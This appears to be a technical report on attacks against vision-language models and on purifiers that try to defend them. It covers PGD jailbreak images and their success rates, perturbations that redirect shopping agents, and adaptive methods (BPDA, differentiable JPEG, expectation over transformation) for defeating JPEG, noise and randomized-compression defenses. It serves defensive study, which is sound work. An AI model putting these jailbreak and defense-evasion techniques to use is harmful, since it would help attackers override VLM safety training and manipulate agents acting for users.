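# Purifying adversarial images with diffusion models and compression before a vision-language model sees them

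## Adversarial images, vision-language models and purification

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model err, usually by changing the pixels too little for a person to notice. Researchers first studied such images on classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, where the worst outcome was a wrong label. A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image together with text and answers in text, so an altered image can do more damage, such as making the model describe things that are not there, choose the wrong product on a web page, or comply with requests it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. Adversarial purification is a family of defenses that process every incoming image, for instance by compressing it or by adding noise and removing it again, to try to destroy the alteration before the image reaches the model.

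### How an image reaches the language model

The language model inside a VLM works on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent short pieces of text called tokens. The rest of the system turns an image into embeddings of the same kind. A vision encoder cuts the image into fixed-size patches and computes a vector for each patch, taking all the other patches into account. Many VLMs take their encoder from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. A connector then maps the encoder's output into the language model's embedding space. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes the connector in LLaVA, a much-studied open VLM, as a small projection layer. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) covers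 other designs, such as BLIP-2, where a set of learned query vectors extracts information from the encoder. The language model receives the image embeddings alongside those of the user's prompt and produces its answer one token at a time.

Every step in this chain is differentiable, so an attacker who has the model's weights can compute which direction to change each pixel value to make a chosen answer more likely. Text tokens are discrete, so the attacker can't follow a gradient directly and has to search by swapping tokens. Images also have far more possible values. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, calculate that a 224 × 224 image, which fills 32 token positions in MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM, can take about 10^362,507 different values. Thirty-two text tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allow 10^128. When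 they ran the same attack through both inputs, the text version needed about 12 times the computation and still reached a worse value of the attack objective than an image attack under a tight pixel limit. They caution that better search methods for text could narrow the gap.

### The perturbation budget and projected gradient descent

Experiments usually limit the attacker to a perturbation budget ε, the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker move each red, green and blue value up or down by at most 8. In symbols, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of the perturbation δ. The budget does not limit how many pixels change, and attacks of this type normally change nearly all of them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that shop on rendered web pages, treats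 8/255 as imperceptible and 64/255 as perceptible. A change of 64/255 is about a quarter of the full range, yet two annotators sorted the perturbed product photos into the right classes at least as accurately as the clean ones.

The usual way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts from a loss, which for a VLM is the negative log-probability of some answer y given the image x and the prompt p, summed over the answer's tokens:

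L(x, p, y) = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x, p)

Raising this loss for the correct answer spoils the model's response. Lowering it for an answer of the attacker's choosing forces that answer. For the case of spoiling a correct answer, one PGD update, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give for classifiers, is

xₖ₊₁ = Π[ xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, p, y)) ]

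The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel value. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value moves up or down by the same step α. If a value is then more than ε from the original or outside the range 0 to 255, the projection Π sets it to the nearest allowed value. Suppose the budget ε is 8/255, the step is 2/255, and a pixel value that began at 120 is now at 127. If the gradient there is positive, the step raises the value to 129 and the projection returns it to 128. To force a chosen answer, the attacker replaces the plus sign with a minus.

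Mądry and colleagues gave an empirical reason for trusting PGD as a test. On small image classifiers, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each test image they examined, and the final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Fox and colleagues also used PGD against VLMs, lowering the question-answering accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate before the attack but lost less accuracy, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness.

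### The standard jailbreak image

A jailbreak image is one whose perturbation makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The construction that later work most often takes as its reference comes from Qi and colleagues. They collected 66 derogatory sentences, aimed at one gender, one race and humanity in general, and searched for the image that makes a model most likely to produce them:

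x_adv = argmin Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | x), over all images x that the budget allows

No request accompanied the image during the search, which ran for 5,000 PGD updates, each on a batch of 8 sentences. The bounded versions started from a photograph of a panda, with perturbation budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255. An unbounded version started from random noise and could use any pixel values. Qi and colleagues then prepended the finished image to harmful instructions not used in the search.

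They wrote 40 such instructions, sampled 10 answers to each from MiniGPT-4, and judged the answers by hand. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced the harmful content.

| Type of request | Unaltered panda | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | Unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on an identity group | 26.2 | 61.5 | 70.0 | 77.7 | 78.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 58.9 | 74.4 | 84.4 | 91.1 |
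| Violence or crime | 50.1 | 80.0 | 87.3 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0 | 50.0 | 73.3 | 53.3 | 63.3 |

Compliance also rose for requests about disinformation and crime, although the 66 sentences covered neither topic. Qi and colleagues compare the effect to prompt tuning, which adapts a frozen language model by optimizing its input instead of its weights. On this account, the image works as a tuned prompt that puts the model into a generally harmful mode. A larger budget did not always give a stronger jailbreak, and 32/255 worked best for violence and for hostility to humanity. The first column shows that MiniGPT-4 complied with half of the violent requests even without an attack. Stronger safety training did not prevent the effect. On a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which had more of this training, the share of toxic text continuations rose from 9.2% to 52.3%.

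The recipe can fail on newer models. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, reran it on Qwen2-VL-7B, and the model's compliance on one benchmark of harmful requests fell to 0.95%, from 18.41% with no attack. Their own method reached 81.59% on the same model. A purifier tested with the 2023 image on a recent VLM may therefore seem to work only because the attack already fails, so an evaluation needs to show first that the attack works on the undefended model.

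### Which harmful images a purifier is for

Optimized perturbations like these work through patterns of pixel values that mean nothing to a person. Other harmful images need no optimization because their harmful content is plainly visible. In FigStep, one of the attacks that Cui and colleagues use for comparison, the attacker prints an unfinished list on an image and asks the model to complete it. Across five open VLMs, FigStep succeeded on an average of 66.54% of harmful requests, compared with 40.57% with no attack, though each request needs its own image. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes a related attack in which the attacker places commands inside an image and the model follows them as if the user had typed them.

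An attacker can also perturb an image so that the model's internal representation of it moves toward that of a different image. The model then fluently describes the wrong scene. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) computed such perturbations on open models and tested them on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacks succeeded in up to 93% of attempts, with no prior queries to the target model.

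Purifiers are meant to remove optimized perturbations, including those that imitate another image. These perturbations depend on fine pixel detail that a viewer would not notice losing. Purification does not suit harmful content that is plainly visible, because a purifier gentle enough to keep a street sign legible will also keep a harmful list legible. Content filters and the model's own training have to handle that problem. Some images fall between these two cases. To make their jailbreak image work on many models, Cui and colleagues optimized it under random shifts, rotations and rescalings and penalized rough pixel noise, and shapes resembling text emerged. Such an image is optimized, but its pattern is large and smooth, so there is less reason to expect a purifier to remove it.

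### Purifiers and the attackers they face

In this report, a purifier is any step that alters every input image to remove possible perturbations and leaves the model itself unchanged. JPEG compression can serve as a purifier, and so can a diffusion model, which is an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses diffusion models this way.

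Adversarial training, the main alternative to purification, changes the model's weights by training it on newly computed perturbations. It takes a lot of compute at this scale, and Malik and colleagues found that it lowers LLaVA's performance on both clean and attacked images unless the vision encoder was already robust. A purifier goes in front of an existing model without changing it, and Nie and colleagues argue that it does not assume a particular attack.

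Purification protects a model only if its operator runs the purifier. Qi and colleagues point out that someone who downloads an open VLM to jailbreak it will leave the purifier out.

How well a purifier works depends heavily on what the attacker knows. A grey-box attacker knows the model but not the purifier, and computes the perturbation on the model alone. Lin and colleagues make this their main threat because, when an agent runs on an open model, any seller who supplies a product photo can download the same weights. Malik and colleagues call an attacker with the same knowledge "black-box", a term that elsewhere means having no access to the weights.

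An adaptive attacker also knows the purifier and searches through the purifier and model together, so the perturbation is optimized to survive purification. This can require BPDA, which substitutes a smooth approximation for steps without a useful gradient, and EOT, which averages gradients over many runs of a randomized defense. Nie and colleagues report that earlier purifiers usually performed worse than adversarial training, particularly against adaptive attackers. Some designers had tested their purifiers only with approximate gradients or gradient-free attacks. Good results against a grey-box attacker therefore don't show how well a purifier works against an attacker who knows about it.

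A transfer attack uses a perturbation computed on one model against another, typically a commercial model whose weights the attacker lacks. For a long time, the evidence suggested that jailbreak images rarely transfer. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open VLMs. The images always jailbroke the models they were computed on, even eight at once, but almost never jailbroke any others. The exceptions were models that shared a starting point with the attacked model and differed only in some added training data. On these, the score for harmful and useful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model.

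Cui and colleagues have since done modestly better. One image computed on Qwen2-VL-7B had an average success rate of 32.26% on three small commercial models, compared with 20.00% for the same requests without an attack. The gap between this result and the 93% that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reached suggests that images that make a closed model misdescribe a scene are currently a greater threat to its operator than images that jailbreak it.

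### What to measure

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended behavior. For jailbreaks, researchers have to choose how to judge success, and the choice affects the measured rate. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, count a response as a success if any of its toxicity scores exceeds 0.5, whereas Cui and colleagues ask a language model whether the response fulfilled the request. For the same 16/255 attack on MiniGPT-4, Qi and colleagues measured 53.6% toxic outputs with one automatic classifier and 46.4% with another.

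The first classifier flagged 34.8% of MiniGPT-4's outputs even with the unaltered panda, so that is the baseline for comparison. Wang and colleagues found that random noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the pixel range raised this rate to 44.1%. A purifier that leaves noise behind could therefore weaken a model's safety by itself.

For tasks with right answers, the corresponding measure is robust accuracy, the accuracy on attacked inputs. It means little unless the attack is also stated. For each page, Lin and colleagues score a defense on the most damaging of several perturbations. They treat accuracy under an adaptive attack as an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it.

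The clean accuracy drop is the accuracy lost on unattacked inputs because of the purifier. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on untouched images and 76 on purified ones, the drop is 4 percentage points. The other figures can mislead badly without this one. For example, replacing every image with a grey rectangle would remove every perturbation, but it would also remove the content the model needs to answer the questions.

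A defender who wants to protect a VLM by purifying its input images has to choose a purifier and its strength. The purifier can be anything from a JPEG encoder to a diffusion model that may take a minute per image. For a diffusion purifier, strength is mainly the noise level t, from 0 (the untouched image) to 1 (pure noise). It needs to be high enough to remove the perturbation without also removing the image's content. The defender also has to choose the test inputs and the judge that evaluates the results, since a setting that preserves photographs of animals may ruin small print. The hardest decision is how strong an attacker to test against, because the purifier that performs best against an attacker who doesn't know about it may not hold up against one who does.

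## Purifying with JPEG compression and other simple transformations

The simplest purifiers are ordinary image operations, such as compressing a picture, blurring it, rounding its pixel values or adding a little random noise. None requires a trained model, and many websites already recompress the pictures that users upload. JPEG compression is the usual choice because it discards fine detail that people barely notice, and a small adversarial perturbation is that kind of detail.

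### How JPEG discards detail

A JPEG encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two color values. The brightness is

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

People see fine detail in brightness better than in color, so most encoders then halve the resolution of the two color channels by averaging each 2 × 2 group of pixels. This averaging largely cancels out a perturbation that alternates in color from one pixel to the next.

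The encoder next cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values, subtracts 128 from every value and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT). This transform rewrites the 64 values of a block as weights on 64 fixed patterns. One pattern is flat, and the others are waves that run across the block, down it or both ways at increasing frequency. If f(x, y) is the value at column x and row y, the weight on the pattern with u half-cycles across and v half-cycles down is

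F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

where C(0) = 1/√2 and C is 1 otherwise. The 64 weights, called coefficients, determine the 64 values exactly, so the transform itself loses nothing.

The loss comes with quantization. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size q(u, v) and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder later multiplies by the same step, so the coefficient that comes back is

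F̂ = q · round(F / q)

The step sizes come from a table, which the quality setting scales. The JPEG standard's example table for brightness has steps ranging from 10 at some low frequencies to 121 at a high one. The widely used library libjpeg takes these values unchanged at quality 50, multiplies them by 0.2 at quality 90 and by 2.5 at quality 20, and rounds the results. After dividing by these steps and rounding, the encoder packs the resulting whole numbers into a file without further loss. To display the picture, the decoder runs the process in reverse and rounds each pixel to a value between 0 and 255.

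In photographs, most high-frequency coefficients are so close to zero that JPEG rounds them to zero. If a perturbation adds a small amount to one of them, the sum also rounds to zero, so compression removes that part of the perturbation.

### A worked example

Suppose that someone changes the brightness of every pixel by +8 or −8 at random, which uses the whole of an 8/255 budget. The resulting change in any one coefficient is a weighted sum of 64 independent pixel changes:

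d = Σᵢ bᵢ δᵢ

The weights bᵢ are the values of that coefficient's pattern. The DCT is orthonormal, so the squares of these weights add up to 1. Each δᵢ has a variance of 8² = 64, so d has a variance of 64 · Σ bᵢ² = 64 and a standard deviation of 8. This holds for all 64 coefficients, so a random perturbation spreads evenly over all frequencies. JPEG's steps are much larger at high frequencies than at low ones.

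If the clean coefficient is zero, the change survives only when it is larger than half a step. The table lists half the step for three brightness patterns and, in brackets, the approximate share of blocks where the random change survives.

| Pattern | Quality 90 | Quality 50 | Quality 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequency (1 half-cycle across, 0 down) | 1 (90%) | 5.5 (49%) | 14 (8%) |
| Middle frequency (3 across, 3 down) | 3 (71%) | 14.5 (7%) | 36.5 (under 0.1%) |
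| Highest frequency (7 across, 7 down) | 10 (21%) | 49.5 (under 0.1%) | 124 (under 0.1%) |

Half the step is larger than 8 for 18 of the 64 patterns at quality 90, 53 at quality 50 and all 64 at quality 20. By this measure, quality 90 mostly removes changes in the highest frequencies, while quality 50 leaves the attacker mainly the lowest frequencies to use.

Real coefficients are often not zero, especially at low frequencies. When a clean coefficient lies close to the boundary between two levels, a tiny change can push it across, and rounding turns that change into a full step. Where clean values are spread evenly between the levels, rounding erases some changes and enlarges others, and the average change stays the same. If the red, green and blue values change independently, the changes partly cancel in the brightness formula, which helps the defender by reducing the standard deviation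 from 8 to about 5.3.

However, an attacker's perturbation need not be random. If the attacker gives the 64 pixel changes the same signs as the middle-frequency pattern in the table, that pattern's coefficient moves by about 52.5 instead of a typical 8, although no pixel changes by more than 8. This exceeds half a step even at quality 20. The attacker can also move the highest-frequency coefficient by at most about 52.5, but at quality 20 it would have to move by 124. An attacker who knows about the compression can therefore concentrate on lower frequencies without making larger pixel changes.

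### Bit depth, noise, random quality and trainable steps

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. With 4 bits per color, there are 16 levels, spaced 17 apart. On a white page background, where every value is 255, rounding removes any change of up to 8. In a textured area with values spread evenly between levels, a change of 8 pushes about 8 in every 17 values across a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by 17, so the average change is still 8. Bit-depth reduction therefore works better on flat graphics than on photographs, and it doesn't take frequency into account.

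Adding Gaussian noise changes every pixel by an independent random amount. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation, not remove it, while leaving the picture readable. Blurring averages neighboring pixels, which weakens high frequencies in both the picture and the perturbation.

SHIELD, a defense for image classifiers that Das and colleagues published in 2018, randomizes JPEG compression. It compresses the image at qualities 20, 40, 60 and 80, then picks one of the four versions at random for each 8 × 8 block of the output. They reasoned that an attacker couldn't prepare for compression that was unpredictable. They also retrained the classifiers on compressed images and combined the predictions of several.

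JPEG-DL, which Salamah and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes JPEG's step sizes trainable. It puts a JPEG layer in front of a neural network and learns the steps together with the network's weights, so the steps can become coarse at frequencies the network doesn't need. Ordinary rounding would block this training, so the layer uses a soft version that outputs a weighted average of the nearby levels, with most of the weight on the closest. The soft rounding has a drawback for defense, since it also gives an attacker a usable gradient. JPEG-DL is also more than a purifier, because it trains the network as well as the compression.

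### Attackers who do not know about the compression

*Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested JPEG on two kinds of jailbreak image, neither optimized to survive compression. One is the standard kind, from Qi and colleagues. Kim and colleagues call it toxic continuation because the image is optimized only to make the model continue a sentence that is already toxic. They suspected that such an image mainly strengthens a tendency the model already has. With a clean image, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two open VLMs, produced harmful continuations about 20% of the time when the text was highly toxic and almost never when it was harmless.

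Their own attack, benign-to-toxic, starts from harmless text, so the image alone has to cause the toxic output. The optimization raises the probability that an insult follows a phrase such as "Humans need". They used this objective in 10% of the optimization steps for InstructBLIP and 20% for LLaVA-1.5, and toxic continuation in the rest. Both attacks had a budget of 32/255. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged unsafe on two collections of harmful requests.

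| Model and requests | Clean image | Attack | No JPEG | Quality 95 | Quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, AdvBench | 62.1 | Toxic continuation | 77.9 | 75.3 | 60.8 |
| | | Benign-to-toxic | 83.6 | 82.9 | 65.6 |
| InstructBLIP, HarmBench | 56.3 | Toxic continuation | 73.7 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| | | Benign-to-toxic | 84.8 | 81.5 | 71.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, AdvBench | 16.9 | Toxic continuation | 25.5 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
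| | | Benign-to-toxic | 58.6 | 39.7 | 34.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, HarmBench | 39.2 | Toxic continuation | 48.0 | 43.3 | 40.8 |
| | | Benign-to-toxic | 75.5 | 52.0 | 49.5 |

On InstructBLIP with AdvBench, JPEG compression at quality 95 barely weakened the toxic-continuation image, while quality 90 reduced its rate to that of the clean image. The benign-to-toxic image's rate fell to 3.5 points above clean. That image was more resistant in other tests, keeping 14.9 of its 28.5 points of advantage over the clean image on HarmBench and 17.9 of 41.7 on LLaVA-1.5 with AdvBench. A stronger attack can therefore remain partly effective after light compression, even if it wasn't designed to resist it.

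Kim and colleagues conclude that JPEG reduces toxic continuation to near-clean levels on both models and all five benchmarks. Their results support this for LLaVA-1.5 but only partly for InstructBLIP. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, InstructBLIP's rate was 83.0% without compression and 82.8% at quality 90, compared with 75.2% for the clean image. They also don't report rates for compressed clean images, so it is hard to separate JPEG's effect on the attack from its effect on the model's ordinary behavior.

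Compression that is too light can apparently make a model's language more toxic. The second judge, a toxic-language classifier called Detoxify, flagged 7.8% of InstructBLIP's answers on AdvBench when the model was shown the uncompressed toxic-continuation image. The figure rose to 17.9% with JPEG compression at quality 95, then fell to 1.7% at quality 90.

JPEG did much better against an attack on shopping agents. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, built a mock web shop in which an agent chooses one of five products and the attacker controls a single product photo. Their attack, PRAC, doesn't try to force particular words or clicks. It maximizes the share of the model's attention to the page that falls on the attacker's photo:

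log [ attention to the photo / attention to the whole page ]

They average this over the output tokens and parts of the model that draw most on the image, and over all five positions on the page. The perturbation budget is 8/255. With clean photos, an agent picks any given product about 20% of the time on average. The table shows how often, in percent, four open models picked the attacker's product.

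| Image the model received | Qwen3-VL | GLM-4.6V | Kimi-VL | EvoCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photo | 19.5 | 21.9 | 20.2 | 21.6 |
| Attacked photo | 93.3 | 82.5 | 97.7 | 75.4 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 26.3 | 24.8 | 28.3 | 32.4 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 21.6 | 22.2 | 19.2 | 27.5 |
| Noise, standard deviation 2/255 | 83.5 | 60.5 | 94.9 | 66.2 |
| Noise, standard deviation 4/255 | 50.7 | 31.6 | 25.1 | 48.2 |
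| Noise, standard deviation 8/255 | 20.6 | 24.4 | 19.3 | 27.8 |
| Light blur (σ = 0.5 pixels) | 58.1 | 55.1 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| Stronger blur (σ = 1 pixel) | 25.1 | 23.6 | 22.3 | 29.8 |
| Brightness lowered by 15/255 | 89.3 | 78.0 | 97.5 | 73.4 |

Removal of the perturbation doesn't fully explain these results. Noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 leaves the whole perturbation in place, yet it brought the attack close to the clean rate on all four models. JPEG compression at quality 90 was nearly as effective, although the worked example suggests that it removes only a modest part of a change this size. Lowering the brightness by 15 had almost no effect, even though it changes almost every pixel more than the attack does. Most likely, PRAC's perturbation depends on precise relations between pixels, which noise and rounding disturb but a uniform shift preserves. If so, much of the protection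 comes from the attack's fragility, and an attacker who optimizes for robustness might regain some of the lost effectiveness.

Seip and Hein object that the effective transformations change the image far more than the attacker is allowed to. JPEG compression at quality 75 changes pixels by up to about 101. But the attacker's limit doesn't apply to the defender, and the largest change to a single pixel is a poor measure of the damage to the whole picture. Their more serious concern is that strong transformations may harm agents that have to read small text, though they did not measure this.

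Noise also failed in a test where JPEG succeeded. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied perturbations that work as hidden instructions. The model still answers the user's question about the picture, but with a slant the attacker has chosen. At a budget of 32/255, attacks aimed at a positive tone raised MiniGPT-4's share of positive answers from 18% to 44%, and attacks aimed at a negative tone raised its share of negative answers from 16% to 33%. JPEG lowered these shares to 23% and 10%, about the clean level, while with Gaussian noise they were 66% and 32%. Zhang and colleagues count noise among the defenses that block the attack, but their own table contradicts this.

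Zhang and colleagues also tried a visible patch instead of a faint perturbation over the whole image. After JPEG compression, the patch still produced 52% positive and 26% negative answers, compared with 54% and 33% before. They left the design of a stealthy attack on these defenses as an open problem.

### Computing a gradient through JPEG

Let J(x) be the compressed version of the image x. An adaptive attacker wants the gradient of the loss L(J(x), p, y) with respect to x. By the chain rule, this is the gradient at the compressed image multiplied by the derivative of J. The color conversion and the DCT are easy to differentiate because both are weighted sums. Rounding is harder because its output stays constant between jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. If a tester inserts JPEG into a standard PGD attack without accounting for this, the gradient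 vanishes and the attack makes no progress. The defense then appears strong even if a slightly more careful attack would break it.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018, gets around this. On the forward pass the attacker runs the real purifier. On the backward pass, when computing gradients, the attacker replaces it with a smooth function that behaves similarly. A compressed image closely resembles the original, so the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged:

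∇ₓ L(J(x), p, y) ≈ ∇_z L(z, p, y), evaluated at z = J(x)

The attacker compresses the current image, computes the gradient at the compressed version and applies the update to the uncompressed one. This takes little compute, but the approximation treats all frequencies alike, so many updates go into high-frequency changes that the next compression erases.

A differentiable JPEG is more faithful. It keeps every step of the real encoder except rounding, which it replaces with a smooth curve. One common choice is

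r(z) = round(z) + (z − round(z))³

A coefficient of 3.4 steps, for example, becomes 3.064 instead of 3. The slope at that point is 3 · 0.4² = 0.48, which tells the attacker that increasing the coefficient will have an effect. For a high-frequency coefficient near zero with a large step, the slope is almost zero. The attacker can therefore use the gradient to focus on frequencies where changes survive. The final test still has to use real JPEG compression because the smooth version is only an approximation.

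### What adaptive attackers achieve

The clearest reversal comes from attacks on encoders. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, worked with ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which map pictures, sounds and text into a shared embedding space. A system built on such an encoder can label a picture by finding the label whose embedding lies closest. The attacker chooses a wrong label y and searches for the perturbation δ that minimizes

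1 − cos( θ(x + δ), θ(y) )

where θ is the encoder and cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The test used 100 photographs, each with a randomly chosen target label.

Without compression, the attack succeeded every time on both encoders. JPEG cut its success to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. Zhang and colleagues then added a differentiable JPEG to the optimization, and success against the compressed pipeline rose to 88% on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP. Without compression, the new images succeeded in 72% of cases on ImageBind and 98% on AudioCLIP, so the defense made this attack more effective on ImageBind.

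Seip and Hein ran the same kind of test on PRAC at quality 75, evaluating the new images under real JPEG compression.

| Attack and defense | Qwen3-VL | GLM-4.6V | Kimi-VL | EvoCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAC, no compression | 93.3 | 82.5 | 97.7 | 75.4 |
| PRAC, quality 75 | 21.6 | 22.2 | 19.2 | 27.5 |
| PRAC optimized through JPEG, quality 75 | 53.3 | 32.4 | 34.4 | 45.1 |

The adaptive attack raised the rate at which Qwen3-VL chose the attacker's product from 21.6% to 53.3%. Seip and Hein say that the adaptive attack recovers much of the loss, which is generous as a description of all four models. On average, the rate rose from 22.6% to 41.3%, compared with 87.2% for the uncompressed attack. The attacker thus regained a little under a third of what compression had taken away, and the rate was still less than half of what it was without JPEG.

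Differences between the two attacks may explain the gap. An illusion has to bring one image close to one embedding, while PRAC's photo has to work in five positions, beside products that the attacker can't choose, and within a budget of only 8/255. The 53.3% result comes from one optimization method, and a longer or better search could do more damage. Compression at quality 75 makes PRAC harder, but an operator can't rely on it to prevent the attack from influencing the agent's choices.

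Such an attack can also take little computation to prepare. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, compute a single perturbation, VEV-UAP, that an attacker can add to any image. They use only the vision encoder, with no text or language model. The perturbation pushes the encoder's value vectors, which carry the content that attention passes between patches, as far as possible from those of the clean image. Targeting value vectors in the middle layers disrupted image classification in 93.6% of cases on LLaVA-1.5, 93.7% on InstructBLIP and 96.0% on Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 21.8%, 40.5% and 88.9% when targeting all layers at once.

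These are success rates without a purifier. The design matters for a defender because one such perturbation also works across VLMs that share an encoder. An attacker who managed to optimize it through a differentiable JPEG would need to do so only once and could reuse the result on every picture and on each of those models.

### Why random quality settings do not rescue the defense

A defender might respond by changing the compression at random, as SHIELD does, so that the attacker can't optimize for one setting. The standard answer is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker stops asking for a perturbation that survives one particular draw, meaning one random run of the purifier, and looks for one that does well on average. The gradient of that average is easy to estimate:

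∇ₓ E[ L(J_r(x), p, y) ] ≈ (1/n) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(J_rⱼ(x), p, y)

Here r stands for the random settings, and r₁ to rₙ are n draws of them. For each PGD update, the attacker compresses the image n times with newly drawn settings, computes a gradient for each version using BPDA or a differentiable JPEG, and averages the gradients.

SHIELD's four qualities allow 4⁷⁸⁴ combinations, about 10⁴⁷², for the 784 blocks of a 224 × 224 image, but an attacker doesn't have to try them all. Each draw samples a quality for every block at once, and a modest number of draws can give a usable estimate of the average gradient. The main drawback for the attacker is computing time, which grows in proportion to n, the number of draws.

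JPEG's structure also helps the attacker, because a change large enough to survive coarse rounding usually survives fine rounding too. For example, one low-frequency brightness coefficient has a rounding step of 14 at quality 50, and steps of 35, 18, 11 and 6 at SHIELD's four qualities. If the clean coefficient is zero and the attacker raises it by 35, it decodes to 35, 36, 33 and 36 respectively.

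| Quality | Step | 35 divided by the step, rounded | Decoded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| 40 | 18 | 2 | 36 |
| 60 | 11 | 3 | 33 |
| 80 | 6 | 6 | 36 |

The model receives nearly the same change whichever quality the defense draws. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can produce this change, since pixel changes with well-chosen signs can move this coefficient by more than 50. The attacker can therefore prepare for the lowest quality in the range instead of guessing the setting. This restricts the attack to fewer frequencies, so random quality can still make it weaker than an attack against a single mild setting.

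In 2019, members of the SHIELD team and a colleague tested the defense against attackers who knew both the compression and the classifiers. A targeted PGD attack on the original version succeeded more than half the time.

The same reasoning applies to added noise. Seip and Hein say that an attacker can include their deterministic transformations in the optimization, which are all of them except Gaussian noise. With EOT, an attacker can also include noise by averaging over samples of it. The good results for noise in their table come from attacks that didn't include it in the optimization.

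Randomness can even help an attacker who can try again. If a perturbation survives one draw in five and each submission gets an independent draw, the chance that at least one of ten submissions succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A person trying to jailbreak a chatbot can keep resubmitting the same image, and a seller's product photo gets a new draw each time an agent loads the page. A fixed quality setting, by contrast, gives the same compressed image every time.

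## Purifying with a diffusion model

JPEG compression discards detail by a fixed rule. A diffusion model is trained on real pictures, so it can replace detail that looks out of place with detail that a real picture might contain. The purifier first adds enough random noise to hide the perturbation, then uses the model to rebuild the image from what is still recognizable.

### How a diffusion model works

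A diffusion model generates images by reversing a process that turns images into noise. The forward direction needs no training. Take an image x, with its pixel values rescaled from 0 to 255 to a range of −1 to 1, and mix it with noise:

x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · z

Here z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, drawn independently for every pixel value. As the noise level t rises from 0 to 1, α(t) falls from 1 to almost 0, so the picture fades while the noise grows.

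A schedule β(t) sets how quickly this happens:

α(t) = exp( −∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds )

*Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) uses a common schedule in which β rises linearly from 0.1 to 20, so the integral gives α(t) = exp(−0.1t − 9.95t²). Many models divide the process into 1,000 steps, so step 150 is t = 0.15.

The trained part is a neural network that receives a noisy image and its noise level and predicts the noise, ẑ. For each training example, the developers pick a clean image, a noise level and some noise at random, mix them by the formula above, and adjust the network to reduce the squared error

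‖ z − ẑ(x(t), t) ‖²

Subtracting the predicted noise and undoing the fading gives an estimate of the clean image:

x̂₀ = ( x(t) − √(1 − α(t)) · ẑ ) / √α(t)

Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and the squared error is lowest when the network predicts their average. A single estimate is therefore blurred at high noise levels.

The same prediction also gives the score, which is the direction in which a noisy image would most quickly become more probable. It equals −ẑ / √(1 − α(t)), apart from the network's errors. Song and colleagues build on a mathematical result that the forward process has an exact reverse, in which the score is the only unknown. To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise and repeats a small update:

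xᵢ₋₁ = ( xᵢ + βᵢ · score(xᵢ) ) / √(1 − βᵢ) + √βᵢ · zᵢ

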